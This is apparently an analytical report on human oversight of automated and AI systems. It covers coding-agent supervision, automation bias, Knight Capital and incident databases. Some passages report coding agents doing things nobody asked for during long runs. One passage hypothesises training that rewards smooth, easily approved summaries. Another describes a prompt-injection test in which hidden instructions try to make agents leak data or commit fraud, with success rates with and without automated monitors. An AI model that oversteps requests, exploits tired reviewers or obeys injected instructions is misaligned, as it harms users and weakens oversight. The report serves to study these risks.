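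Giving the crew a greater role would help only if they had the skills to use it, and an Army briefing from July 2003 suggests that many did not. The briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), found that Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied". The laboratory studies predict this loss of skill, though here the Army's choice of training seems to have caused it at least as much as the automation did. The identification failures matter just as much because they reduce the time an officer has to intervene. An officer who sees every friendly aircraft on one screen can check in a few seconds what would otherwise take a radio call.

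### What developers do while the agent works

The damage coding agents do is rarely fatal, and their supervisors can usually undo it, which makes supervision easier, at least in principle. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee agents at work. Twelve worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, all on different teams.

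The developers described oversight at four points. Before giving an agent any work, they set limits, such as a list of things it may never delete. They then planned the task with the agent, often splitting it into pieces small enough to test one at a time. While the agent worked, they could watch its log and interrupt. Afterwards they reviewed its work.

A developer is on the loop for an agent's individual actions only while watching it work, and the developers hardly ever did. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning as it worked, and the few who did mostly skimmed. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One had learned that an agent starts doing things nobody asked for after half an hour to an hour. One developer said that correcting an agent that has gone wrong doesn't get it back on track, so he stops it, rewrites the request and starts again.

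Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers didn't watch the agents because they had already split the work into small tasks that an agent finishes quickly. That seems reasonable, since a 40-second task is over by the time someone has read its log.

Reviewing an agent's code after it is written can still catch mistakes before they reach customers, because new code usually affects them only once a developer adds it to the shared product. A developer who reviews the code at that point is out of the loop while the agent writes it but in the loop for its release. One developer read and approved every line because he might have to explain the code in a meeting. Others assumed that the agent had followed its plan or that code which passed its tests was correct, or they looked over a summary. Some trusted the agent when it used a programming language or library they didn't know, where they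 were least able to catch a mistake.

This kind of review doesn't cover commands that take effect at once, such as a deletion in a live database. Limits set beforehand have to stop the harmful ones. A list of forbidden deletions applies before the command runs, so it doesn't depend on a supervisor reacting quickly or staying attentive, but it can only stop deletions that somebody thought of in advance.

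### From approving to interrupting

Interviews with 17 people can't show how common any of this is. Anthropic's February 2026 study of its agent Claude Code covers far more users but gives much less detail about what they were thinking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 5% for new users.

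Anthropic thinks this shows that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, they move from in the loop to on the loop. The company concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion too, but the low rate at which people refuse dangerous commands at permission prompts also supports it.

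The rising interruption rate is much weaker evidence that users are watching well. Nobody recorded how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt, so the share they caught is unknown. Anthropic classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which resembles the long runs that made the interviewed developers suspicious. Other users had enough help to continue alone, or wanted to do the next step themselves. Anthropic adds that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input.

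Longer turns are harder to supervise. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for a user to watch in full. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A developer who starts a turn that long will probably do something else while it runs, and participants in the flight simulator missed the most faults when they were also doing other tasks.

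The agent can also stop by itself. Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A question puts the user back in the loop for that step, and the agent waits while she thinks. Of Claude's stops, 35% offered a choice between approaches and 11% asked for approval or confirmation. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent has no reason to ask before deleting a table if it doesn't realise it has the wrong one.

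### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the cases left for the operator are the rare and difficult ones. Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this problem worse. The user has to follow plans, tool calls and reasoning that arrive faster than anyone can read, while doing her own work. She grows tired of approving things, relies on shortcuts and gradually loses the expertise she needs to spot mistakes.

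Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of what the agents do. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training will reward confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next user even less careful. This is a hypothesis, and they don't demonstrate it in any deployed agent, but it could happen without bad intentions as long as developers treat approval as a sign of quality.

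One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations only help people who read them attentively, and can be wrong. They also doubt that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, since nobody has yet shown that this is possible.

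Their claim combines several effects that work at different speeds. A person who has clicked through 50 prompts this afternoon is tired, and a night's sleep may fix that. Someone who hasn't seen a failure for two months has become complacent, and the next failure may correct that. A programmer who has barely written code for three years has lost a skill, which takes much longer to rebuild. Evidence for one effect is not evidence for the others. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused fewer of them as a session went on, which fits fatigue but isn't evidence of lost skill. The brain-activity study that Mitchell and colleagues cite was of people writing essays with a language model, not overseeing an agent.

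There is some evidence against the argument about complacency. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) describes a "first automation failure effect", in which people who have only seen flawless automation respond badly when it first goes wrong. But it also cites a 2003 study by Merlo, Wickens and Yeh, in which experience with imperfect automation corrected people's trust and could even improve their performance. Coding agents make mistakes every day, while Gouraud and colleagues write about systems that fail once in ten million hours. Today's agents may therefore be too unreliable to make an experienced user complacent the way an autopilot does, in which case the danger of complacency grows as the agents improve.

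Practice with deliberate errors may help too. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes a simulated air-separation plant whose control program made wrong decisions on purpose, so that human operators had to take over. An operator who had trained with the program scored better than one who had not, but with only two operators, this is little more than an anecdote. Both operators always took at least 114 seconds to take over after a wrong decision.

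The flight-simulator result raises a more basic doubt about whether overseeing itself weakens people's ability to detect faults. If people who only watch keep that ability, the harm comes from overseeing while doing another job. A company could then separate the two roles and give its reviewers some unassisted work to keep their skills up. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both measures, but they would presumably answer that an ordinary user of an agent has nobody else to do the watching.

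A direct test would be to plant harmful actions in the same developers' work at intervals over a year or two, and compare their catch rate with that of colleagues who still write most of their code by hand. If the developers caught as many at the end as at the start, and as many as their colleagues, the claim about lasting damage would be wrong. If their catch rate fell during each day but recovered by the next morning, shorter shifts would solve most of the problem. Nobody seems to have run such a test. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors as a routine check on reviewers, so a company that followed their advice would collect most of the data needed.

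## Out of the loop: whether acting alone means more potential harm

A company that plants errors can find out how many its reviewers catch. If it has no reviewers, it already knows that the answer is none. That is why many people expect systems that act alone to be the most dangerous. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A person between a system's output and its effect can stop harmful outputs.
2. The further out of the loop the person stands, the fewer harmful outputs they stop.
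3. Other things are equal: systems at different positions act equally often, go wrong equally often and do equal damage when they go wrong.
4. So the further out the person stands, the more harm the system can do.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The premises about people stopping harm are roughly true, with important exceptions. But people mostly use the ranking to compare one system with another, and in those comparisons the assumption that other things are equal is nearly always false.

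### What a check is worth

The harm to expect from a system over some period is the product of four numbers:

expected harm = number of actions × chance that an action is harmful × (1 − catch rate) × severity

Whether a human is in, on or out of the loop mainly affects the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that get caught. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and 10 of them are harmful. The table uses catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, where testers refused 13.6% and the automated check blocked 89%.

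| Check on each action | Harmful actions that get through | Harm at $40 each | Harm at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $400 | $10,000 |
| A person approves | 8.6 | $346 | $8,640 |
| An automated check approves | 1.1 | $44 | $1,100 |

The rates are only for illustration, and a clerk who checks refunds might catch 5% of the mistakes or 75%.

An approver reduces harm a little within a column, but a small rise in the cost of each mistake from one column to another can outweigh her help. An unwatched system whose mistakes cost $40 each does $400 of harm, and a system with an approver does more than that once its mistakes cost over $46 each. If the approver were as good as the automated check, her system's mistakes would have to cost about $364 each to do the same harm, and if she caught 99% of them, $4,000. Even catching 99% of mistakes only divides the harm by a hundred, and a mistaken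 air strike is far more than a hundred times as severe as a mistaken refund.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, derive almost the same formula for a single decision. They multiply the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the severity of the harm. The second factor is one minus the catch rate. They show that it equals the chance that a faulty output is carried out, provided that every faulty output does harm once carried out.

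Their proof also requires that the level of automation not change how often the system fails. They name two ways this could be false. A company might test a system more thoroughly before letting it run alone, which would make automation look safer than it is. Or a system that runs alone might handle more decisions and so encounter more unusual cases, which would make automation look worse.

### When waiting does the damage

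A system that acts without human approval is not necessarily more dangerous than one that only advises people. People are out of the loop with an airbag, because it inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a crash and nobody can approve it or stop it. A parole board that consults a risk score is in the loop, because the score has no effect until the board decides, but that doesn't make the score less dangerous than the airbag.

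Errors in the risk score affect people's liberty. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. American courts have used it in setting bail and sentences. ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones, though the company that sold it disputed the analysis. How strongly such scores sway officials is a separate question, but one judge admitted that the score had swayed them towards a harsher sentence.

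Defenders of the ranking can fairly reply that airbags and risk scores do different jobs, and that they only claimed a ranking with other things equal. Automatic defibrillators allow a closer comparison, because they come in two versions that differ in little besides their position on the scale. One version delivers the shock by itself when it detects a heart rhythm that a shock might correct, and the other tells a bystander to press a button. The bystander can prevent a harmful shock by holding back if somebody is still touching the patient. But she can also freeze, and the patient's chance of survival falls with every minute she hesitates. It isn't obvious which version does less harm.

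The formula counts only the harmful actions that get through, so it leaves out the good ones that a person blocks or delays. If an unpaid refund does almost no harm, this omission hardly matters, and adding a person with a veto can't make things much worse, since a veto can only remove actions. For a defibrillator, the omission matters as much as everything in the formula. The claim that a person in the loop reduces harm therefore needs the condition that doing nothing is safe.

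Keeping a person in the loop also works only if that person wants to prevent the harm. Apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images only produce a picture, and the user decides whether to send it to somebody. That user is in the loop by definition, but is also the one causing the harm. Hoffmann found dozens of incidents of this kind in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses.

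A spam filter and a military targeting list differ mainly in how severe their errors are. The filter judges every message on its own. If it misfiled one in a thousand, someone who receives 50 messages a day would lose about 18 a year to a junk folder, where most could still be found. An officer approves each name on a targeting list, but a wrong approval can kill a person who should never have been on it, and no plausible number of misfiled emails would do as much harm. If the disputed reports about the Israeli system Lavender are right, about one name in ten was wrong.

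### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

These comparisons count against the ranking, but in one real case, taking people out of the loop made an ordinary error far more harmful. On August 1, 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had forgotten to copy new code onto one of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the stock exchanges.

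The forgotten server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program was meant to split a customer's order into small ones and stop once it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop, and nobody had tested the program since. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the program on. When the market opened, the server received 212 customer orders and kept sending small orders for each one, even after it was filled. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

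That is almost 1,500 trades a second, at an average loss of about $115 each. The harm came from the number of trades, since no single one did much damage or would have looked alarming to a clerk.

Position can affect that number too, which is the best argument for the ranking. If Knight had required someone to approve each trade with a click, and that person had refused nothing and taken 1.2 seconds per click, like the Cigna doctors in ProPublica's report, only 2,250 trades would have gone through in 45 minutes instead of 4 million. At the same average loss per trade, Knight would have lost about $260,000, so the delay alone would have prevented more than 99.9% of the loss.

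Nobody could run such a firm. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, and it had automated its orders because people are slow. But the example shows that the expected harm, an average that treats each action separately, leaves out the way software errors repeat until somebody notices. If "potential harm" means the worst thing that could plausibly happen, removing the person raises it more than you would expect from the catch rate.

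Knight did have people watching, though they didn't check individual orders, and they did badly. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool gave no alarms, didn't display the limits they were supposed to enforce, and lagged when trading was heavy. While orders were still going out, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which spread the fault to those servers as well.

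So a person with the power to intervene can make things worse. The claim that people stop harmful outputs is about refusing an action, but Knight's staff had to repair a running system they didn't yet understand, which is harder. Disconnecting it would have been a veto, but Knight had no procedure for when to do that.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account in question but never connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so a computer that stopped trading at the limit might have ended the episode almost as soon as it began. (The account also held positions from other sources, so such a stop would sometimes have halted legitimate trading.) The SEC faulted Knight for lacking automatic limits of this kind, which the SEC's market access rule requires, and for not having a second technician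 check the installation. It didn't suggest that a person should approve orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

Srivastava and Sah use Knight to compare two remedies. They put the expected loss at $74 million with a switch that halts trading within five minutes and human approval of abnormal orders, and at $45 million with thorough testing of new code. I wouldn't rely on these figures, since they chose most of the inputs and worked backwards from the loss to a 98% chance of failure, and a single failure doesn't show how likely it was. But the comparison is a fair reminder that a firm can reduce harm without changing anyone's place in the loop.

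### A machine that checks the machine

The scale doesn't account for automatic trading limits, so a router with a hard limit and a router without one are both out of the loop. It doesn't account for Claude Code's automated check either, even though that check did better than the human approvers in Anthropic's experiment. The argument for the ranking depends on the assumption that nothing else will stop a harmful action if the person doesn't.

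Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run a test that gives some idea of how much can vary while the human's role stays the same. The test covered 72 scenarios in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, hoping to make the agent leak data or commit fraud. The evaluators ran each scenario ten times, with nobody approving the agent's actions.

| Agent and check | Share of attacks that succeeded |
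|---|---|
| Anthropic's models with an automated check | 0% |
| Anthropic's models with no check | 0.09% on average |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with an automated check | 5.83% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with no check | 19.03% |

All four rows show systems that are out of the loop. The check clearly made a difference to OpenAI's model, but the choice of model mattered more. In terms of the formula, the chance that an action is harmful varied more than the catch rate did. Anthropic paid for the test and sells the model that did best, and OpenAI had already released a new version of its check when Anthropic published the results. A reader who distrusts the comparison between companies can still compare the two rows for OpenAI's model, which differ by a factor of three.

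Srivastava and Sah propose a measure of automation that scores a system on who decides, how hard it is to override and how slowly anyone detects a failure, then takes the worst of the three scores. A shop where a clerk approves every refund but errors surface only at the end of the month would score near the top, which seems right as a statement about risk. Hoffmann describes an algorithm in Arkansas that set the hours of home care for disabled people and got them wrong for over 19% of recipients. Neither the state agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to look. But the measure no longer shows whether a person is in, on or out of the loop, since systems with quite different human roles could get the same score.

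### Rules that rate the harm first

The argument holds only for one system at a time. Suppose a shop removes the clerk who checks its AI agent's refunds and puts nothing in his place. If the agent, the volume and the kinds of refund stay the same, and an unpaid refund does no harm, more mistakes will get through. How many more depends on how many the clerk was catching, which could be almost none. The ranking fails between different systems, partly because sensible people don't assign positions on the scale at random.

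Singapore advises companies to match a person's involvement to the probability and severity of harm. Canada's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts federal agencies' decisions into four impact levels by how serious their effects are and how hard they are to reverse. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. By this logic, a computer might renew a fishing licence alone but not refuse somebody a residence permit. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk.

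Srivastava and Sah reach the same policy by calculation. They add up the cost of running a system, the cost of overseeing it and the expected loss, and look for the level of automation with the lowest total. That level falls as failures become more likely or more severe.

These rules use a system's potential harm to set its position on the scale, whereas the ranking uses its position to judge the harm. The rules make more sense than the ranking, but they depend on the person catching errors. If an approver catches 13.6% of severe errors, the rest remain, and the paperwork will still record that a human decided.

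Britain's treatment of foreign students' English tests shows how badly human approval can fail, even with two approvers. As Hoffmann recounts, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take the test, and two members of staff had to agree before a flagged result became invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, a sign that it was broken. The staff classed more than half of the flagged tests as invalid and all the rest as questionable. The government then cancelled thousands of visas. A rule that rates harm first would have put people in the loop, but this process already had them.

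The rules also work poorly where harm is both severe and fast. Applied literally, a rule that reserved the gravest decisions for humans would require a person to approve an airbag's deployment. A regulator can avoid this by asking what happens if nobody acts in time, and by requiring testing or a hard limit instead of human approval where the outcome would be bad.

### Why incident counts mislead

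When companies follow such rules, counting incidents by the system's position on the scale gives a misleading result. Suppose a company's agent makes 10,000 payments of $40 by itself and 10,000 payments of $10,000 that a clerk must approve. Ten payments in each group are mistakes, and the clerk catches half of the mistakes in the second group. The payments the agent makes alone then account for twice as many incidents, ten compared with five, but those ten total $400 and the other five total $50,000.

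| | Payments of $40, nobody checks | Payments of $10,000, clerk approves |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes made | 10 | 10 |
| Mistakes that get through | 10 | 5 |
| Loss | $400 | $50,000 |
| Loss without the clerk | $400 | $100,000 |

The clerk saved $50,000, but a researcher who compared the two groups would find 125 times as much loss where a human was in the loop. She might conclude that approval is dangerous, or at least useless. The difference in losses is a selection effect, like the higher death rate in intensive care than on ordinary wards.

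The effect can also run the other way. If a company lets only its most reliable systems act alone, those systems will have few incidents, and the record will make removing people look safe. People who use either kind of data to argue about autonomy are often describing how companies choose which systems act alone.

Incident records also contain only failures. CSET's coding scheme counts a human as in the loop when the system suggests an action and the person actively chooses to go ahead. An incident with a human in the loop is therefore usually one where the person accepted a harmful output, since refusing it would normally have prevented both the harm and the news story. So a list of incidents is not enough to calculate how often people catch harmful outputs.

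### What the databases record

Several databases classify incidents by position. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, CSET's annotators sorted systems into three levels that closely match the three positions, with two annotators independently classifying each incident. They applied the scheme to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, when CSET stopped the work. Hoffmann's later study sorted a random sample of 200 incidents from the same database by how the harm came about. The most common mechanism, in 89 incidents, was a failure of the AI itself, such as an error or a biased result. Such a failure can cause harm whether or not a person approves the system's actions, so we can learn little about position from this finding. Hoffmann concludes more generally that a system's context and management predict harm better than its capabilities do.

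The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor with about 14,800 incidents and hazards. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's proposed reporting form, which has four levels of autonomy, the three positions plus one for systems that only support a human. Reporters must give the severity and type of harm, but the level of autonomy is optional.

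The form also asks for the system's "maximum" level of autonomy, which may not be the level at which it was working when the harm occurred. The Altius drone can run with its operator in, on or out of the loop, so it would presumably count as out of the loop even for a strike that an operator had approved. A researcher testing the ranking would need to know the level in use when the harm occurred.

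The entries are also unreliable evidence about position because they are based on news stories, which often don't mention whether anybody could have intervened. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor finds events in the news, and that a language model fills in details such as severity from the top three articles on each event.

Some entries listed as incidents are far from what the ranking is about. An OECD entry from May 2026 lists Ukrainian gun turrets that find and shoot down enemy drones as an incident with humans out of the loop. The recorded harm is property damage, meaning the attacking drones. The turrets were working as intended and probably protecting people. Another OECD out-of-the-loop entry concerns an AI pilot for an unmanned combat jet, which had harmed nobody.

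The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes the large majority of reported incidents to AI systems under human control, and finds that the number attributed to fully autonomous systems has fallen every year since 2022. These totals don't show that autonomous systems are less dangerous. Most AI systems in those years had a human user, so most incidents would involve one even if autonomous systems were far more dangerous. For example, if a million systems with a human in the loop produce 90 incidents and a thousand without one produce 10, the second group has 10% of the incidents but over a hundred times the rate. The tracker can't give such rates because it doesn't count the systems in use. It also relies on voluntary reports, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?* describes its patterns as indicative because nobody has yet validated the classifications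 systematically.

The missing reports are unlikely to come from companies. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the American securities filings of the companies involved. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. For the rest, the public record depends largely on what journalists find interesting, and they are more likely to cover a wrongful arrest than a thousand wrongly filtered emails.

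*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws more modest conclusions from this kind of material. Its two coders sorted 695 publicly documented failures of AI agents by low and high autonomy. They inferred nothing from the sizes of the two groups, because the collection reflects which failures became public, not how often failures occur. They compared how the same kind of breakdown looked in each group, and what the people involved could still notice, control or repair once the agent had acted without them.

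## Advice that people reliably follow

A person in the loop can have either of two different jobs. The refund clerk may click "approve" and let the agent send the money, or the agent may only recommend a refund and the clerk sends the money himself.

The clerk who makes the payment himself seems better protected against a bad recommendation. Making the payment takes some work, during which he might notice that the customer already had a refund last week. On a busy day he may not get round to it, and then the bad recommendation does no harm. But this protection only applies when the agent recommends doing something. If it recommends refusing the refund, the clerk follows the advice by moving on to the next customer, which he is more likely to do on a busy day.

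The agent that can't pay produces only advisory output, meaning a score, ranking, warning or recommendation that takes effect only if a person acts on it. Such output may settle nearly everything that happens or nearly nothing. The difference lies in its influence, which is how much the chance of a human action changes when the advice changes and the case stays the same:

influence = P(person acts | advised to act) − P(person acts | advised not to act)

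The vertical bar means "given that", and both probabilities refer to the same cases. If a clerk pays 90% of a batch of claims when the agent recommends paying them, and would pay 30% of the same batch if it recommended refusing them, the agent's influence is 0.6. An influence of zero means the advice makes no difference. An influence of one means the person always follows the advice, so the shop could connect the agent to the bank account without changing any payments.

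### Two offices that agree with the computer 95% of the time

Organisations rarely know how much their software influences people's decisions. They usually report agreement, the share of cases in which the person's decision matches the advice, but agreement can be high whether or not the advice changed any decisions.

Suppose two offices each decide 1,000 claims using software that recommends decisions, and in both the clerks' decisions match the recommendations 950 times. In the experienced office, the clerks have a firm view on 950 claims and would stick to it whatever the software recommended. The recommendation matches their view on 900 of these. On the 50 claims where they have no firm view, they would have decided differently on their own, but they follow the recommendation. So they would have agreed with the software on 90% of claims without seeing its advice. In the overworked office,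 the clerks accept whatever the software recommends on 950 claims and reject it on the 50 where they happen to know better.

| | Experienced office | Overworked office |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the clerks decide the same way whatever the advice | 950 | 50 |
| Claims on which they do what the advice recommends | 50 | 950 |
| Decisions that match the advice | 950 | 950 |
| Decisions that would match if every recommendation were reversed | 100 | 1,000 |
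| Influence | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A fault that reversed every recommendation would change 50 decisions in the experienced office and 950 in the overworked one. The offices' ordinary records don't show this, because each claim gets one recommendation and one decision. Measuring influence requires varying the advice while the case stays the same.

Researchers usually test how advice affects decisions by giving participants invented cases and choosing at random who gets which advice. This is hard to do with real cases, since no police force would agree to have some of its officers misinformed about whether a woman is in danger.

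The substitutes each have a weakness. An agency can withhold the advice in randomly chosen cases, which shows the effect of having advice but understates how far opposite advice would move people. It can ask for a decision before showing the advice, but someone who has already committed to an answer may be harder to sway. It can also compare cases on either side of a cutoff. If a score of 14 brings a recommendation of release and 15 brings one of prison, defendants with those scores are nearly alike but get opposite advice. Comparing the decisions in their cases gives a good estimate of the advice's influence, though only for defendants near the cutoff.

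High influence makes bad advice more harmful, but it also makes good advice more useful, so it isn't bad in itself. The harm depends on both how strongly the advice influences people and how often it is wrong.

### Prompts that contradicted the gauges

The best-known figures on automation bias come from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which put 80 students in a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had a computer aid that prompted them to press. The researchers told this half that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but could be wrong. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six that needed a response and gave a false prompt on another six.

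On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six false prompts (65%), although their gauges showed that nothing was wrong. They missed 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce (41%). Students without the aid missed 3% of the same events.

In *Automation*, a report on the work for NASA, Skitka writes that the aided students responded correctly to about 94% of the real events that the aid announced and noticed 59% of those it didn't. The 35-point difference is a rough estimate of the aid's influence. The false prompts probably had more influence, because hardly anyone presses a button for a gauge in its normal range without a prompt. Nearly all of the 65% is therefore likely due to the aid, though the experiment didn't test this.

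The students with the aid still did better overall, getting 88.67 of the 100 events right on average, against 83.68 for those without it, because the aid was right 88 times. Following it was a sensible policy, but it worked badly in the 12 cases where the aid was wrong.

In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka's group tried several remedies. Adding a second crew member, instructing students to verify every prompt, and showing the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference. Students who learned about the bias itself obeyed 2.59 of six false prompts on average, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

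Professional pilots did no better in a more realistic simulator. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire that they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Nearly all then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, so asking people how they use advice is a poor way to find out.

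### Five résumés in four minutes

Researchers can study hiring software with a nearly ideal design, because they can write résumés of equal quality and then change the software's recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people in the United States four minutes to pick three of five candidates for an interview. Two candidates were white and two were black, Asian or Hispanic. Names and club memberships indicated their race, and reviewers had rated all four as about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers threw out any trial in which someone picked him, which removed some people who weren't reading.

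Everyone therefore ended up with two candidates of one race and one of the other. A simulated AI made the recommendations, favouring white candidates, candidates of the other race or neither. These were the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager.

| Recommendations | Chance that the person picked mostly white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| One white candidate and one other | 49% |
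| Both white candidates | 90% |
| Both of the other candidates | 9% |

The influence was 0.90 − 0.09, or about 0.81, for well-paid jobs and about 0.71 for badly paid jobs. An experiment that only compared biased advice with no advice would have found half as large an effect for well-paid jobs, about 0.41.

These figures are probably about as high as one could expect. The candidates were equally good, so nobody had a reason to resist the software's recommendation, and nobody had to work with the person they picked. A recruiter who finds one candidate clearly better might well ignore the software. But near-ties are common when hundreds of people apply for one job, and software that pushes every recruiter the same way may do more harm than individual prejudices, which partly cancel out. Recruiters' judgement can offset the software's bias only if some of them distrust it, and distrust didn't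 help much here. People who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates for well-paid jobs when the software favoured non-white candidates.

### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

A medical diagnosis can usually be judged right or wrong, unlike a choice between résumés of equal quality. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

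The doctors with sound advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and those with flawed advice did so in 76.1%. That gap is an average over all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the flawed-advice group did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered its accuracy by about 29 percentage points on the cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

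This trial was small and used invented patients, but a study of mammograms supports the same conclusion. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, along with suggested categories that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product that erred on 12 images in 40 would presumably lose its users' trust within weeks, so the study shows how readers perform while they still trust the system.

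### Advice from a chatbot

Chatbots now advise far more people than any hospital system does. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

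This figure measures agreement with the advice, though it looks similar to the mammogram results. No participants received the opposite advice, so we don't know how many would have done the same things anyway. Someone who worries about sleeping badly and goes to bed earlier after being told to may already have been about to try it. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice, so much of the 75.6% may reflect people's willingness to say they followed a mild suggestion. All the answers are self-reported.

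Other results in the study are more direct evidence about influence. The researchers gave the chatbot personal information about a random half of the people with problems. Of these, 77.7% followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of the rest, so tailoring the advice raised the rate by about four percentage points. People also followed surprising advice more often, and such advice is presumably less likely to match what they already planned, but this is only a correlation. The share who reported following the advice stayed above 60% when the stakes were high, which is concerning if the influence is large.

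People don't accept everything a chatbot tells them, though. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification.

### Clerks in Poland and police in Spain

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, the software's role was to advise caseworkers, and the profiles carried different rights and obligations. The caseworker interviewed the person at a computer, choosing answers from fixed lists, and the software turned the answers into a score. *Profiling von Arbeitslosen*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that 2% of people got the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third, and that the profile determined which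 kinds of help they could apply for.

Clerks could change the profile, but the rules made this difficult. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in 2015 that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. That rate alone doesn't establish that the software had much influence, but *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* explains that the government presented the tool as a way to standardise assessments that varied across the country. If offices had been judging similar people differently and then almost always kept the profile the software gave, the software must have changed many of their decisions.

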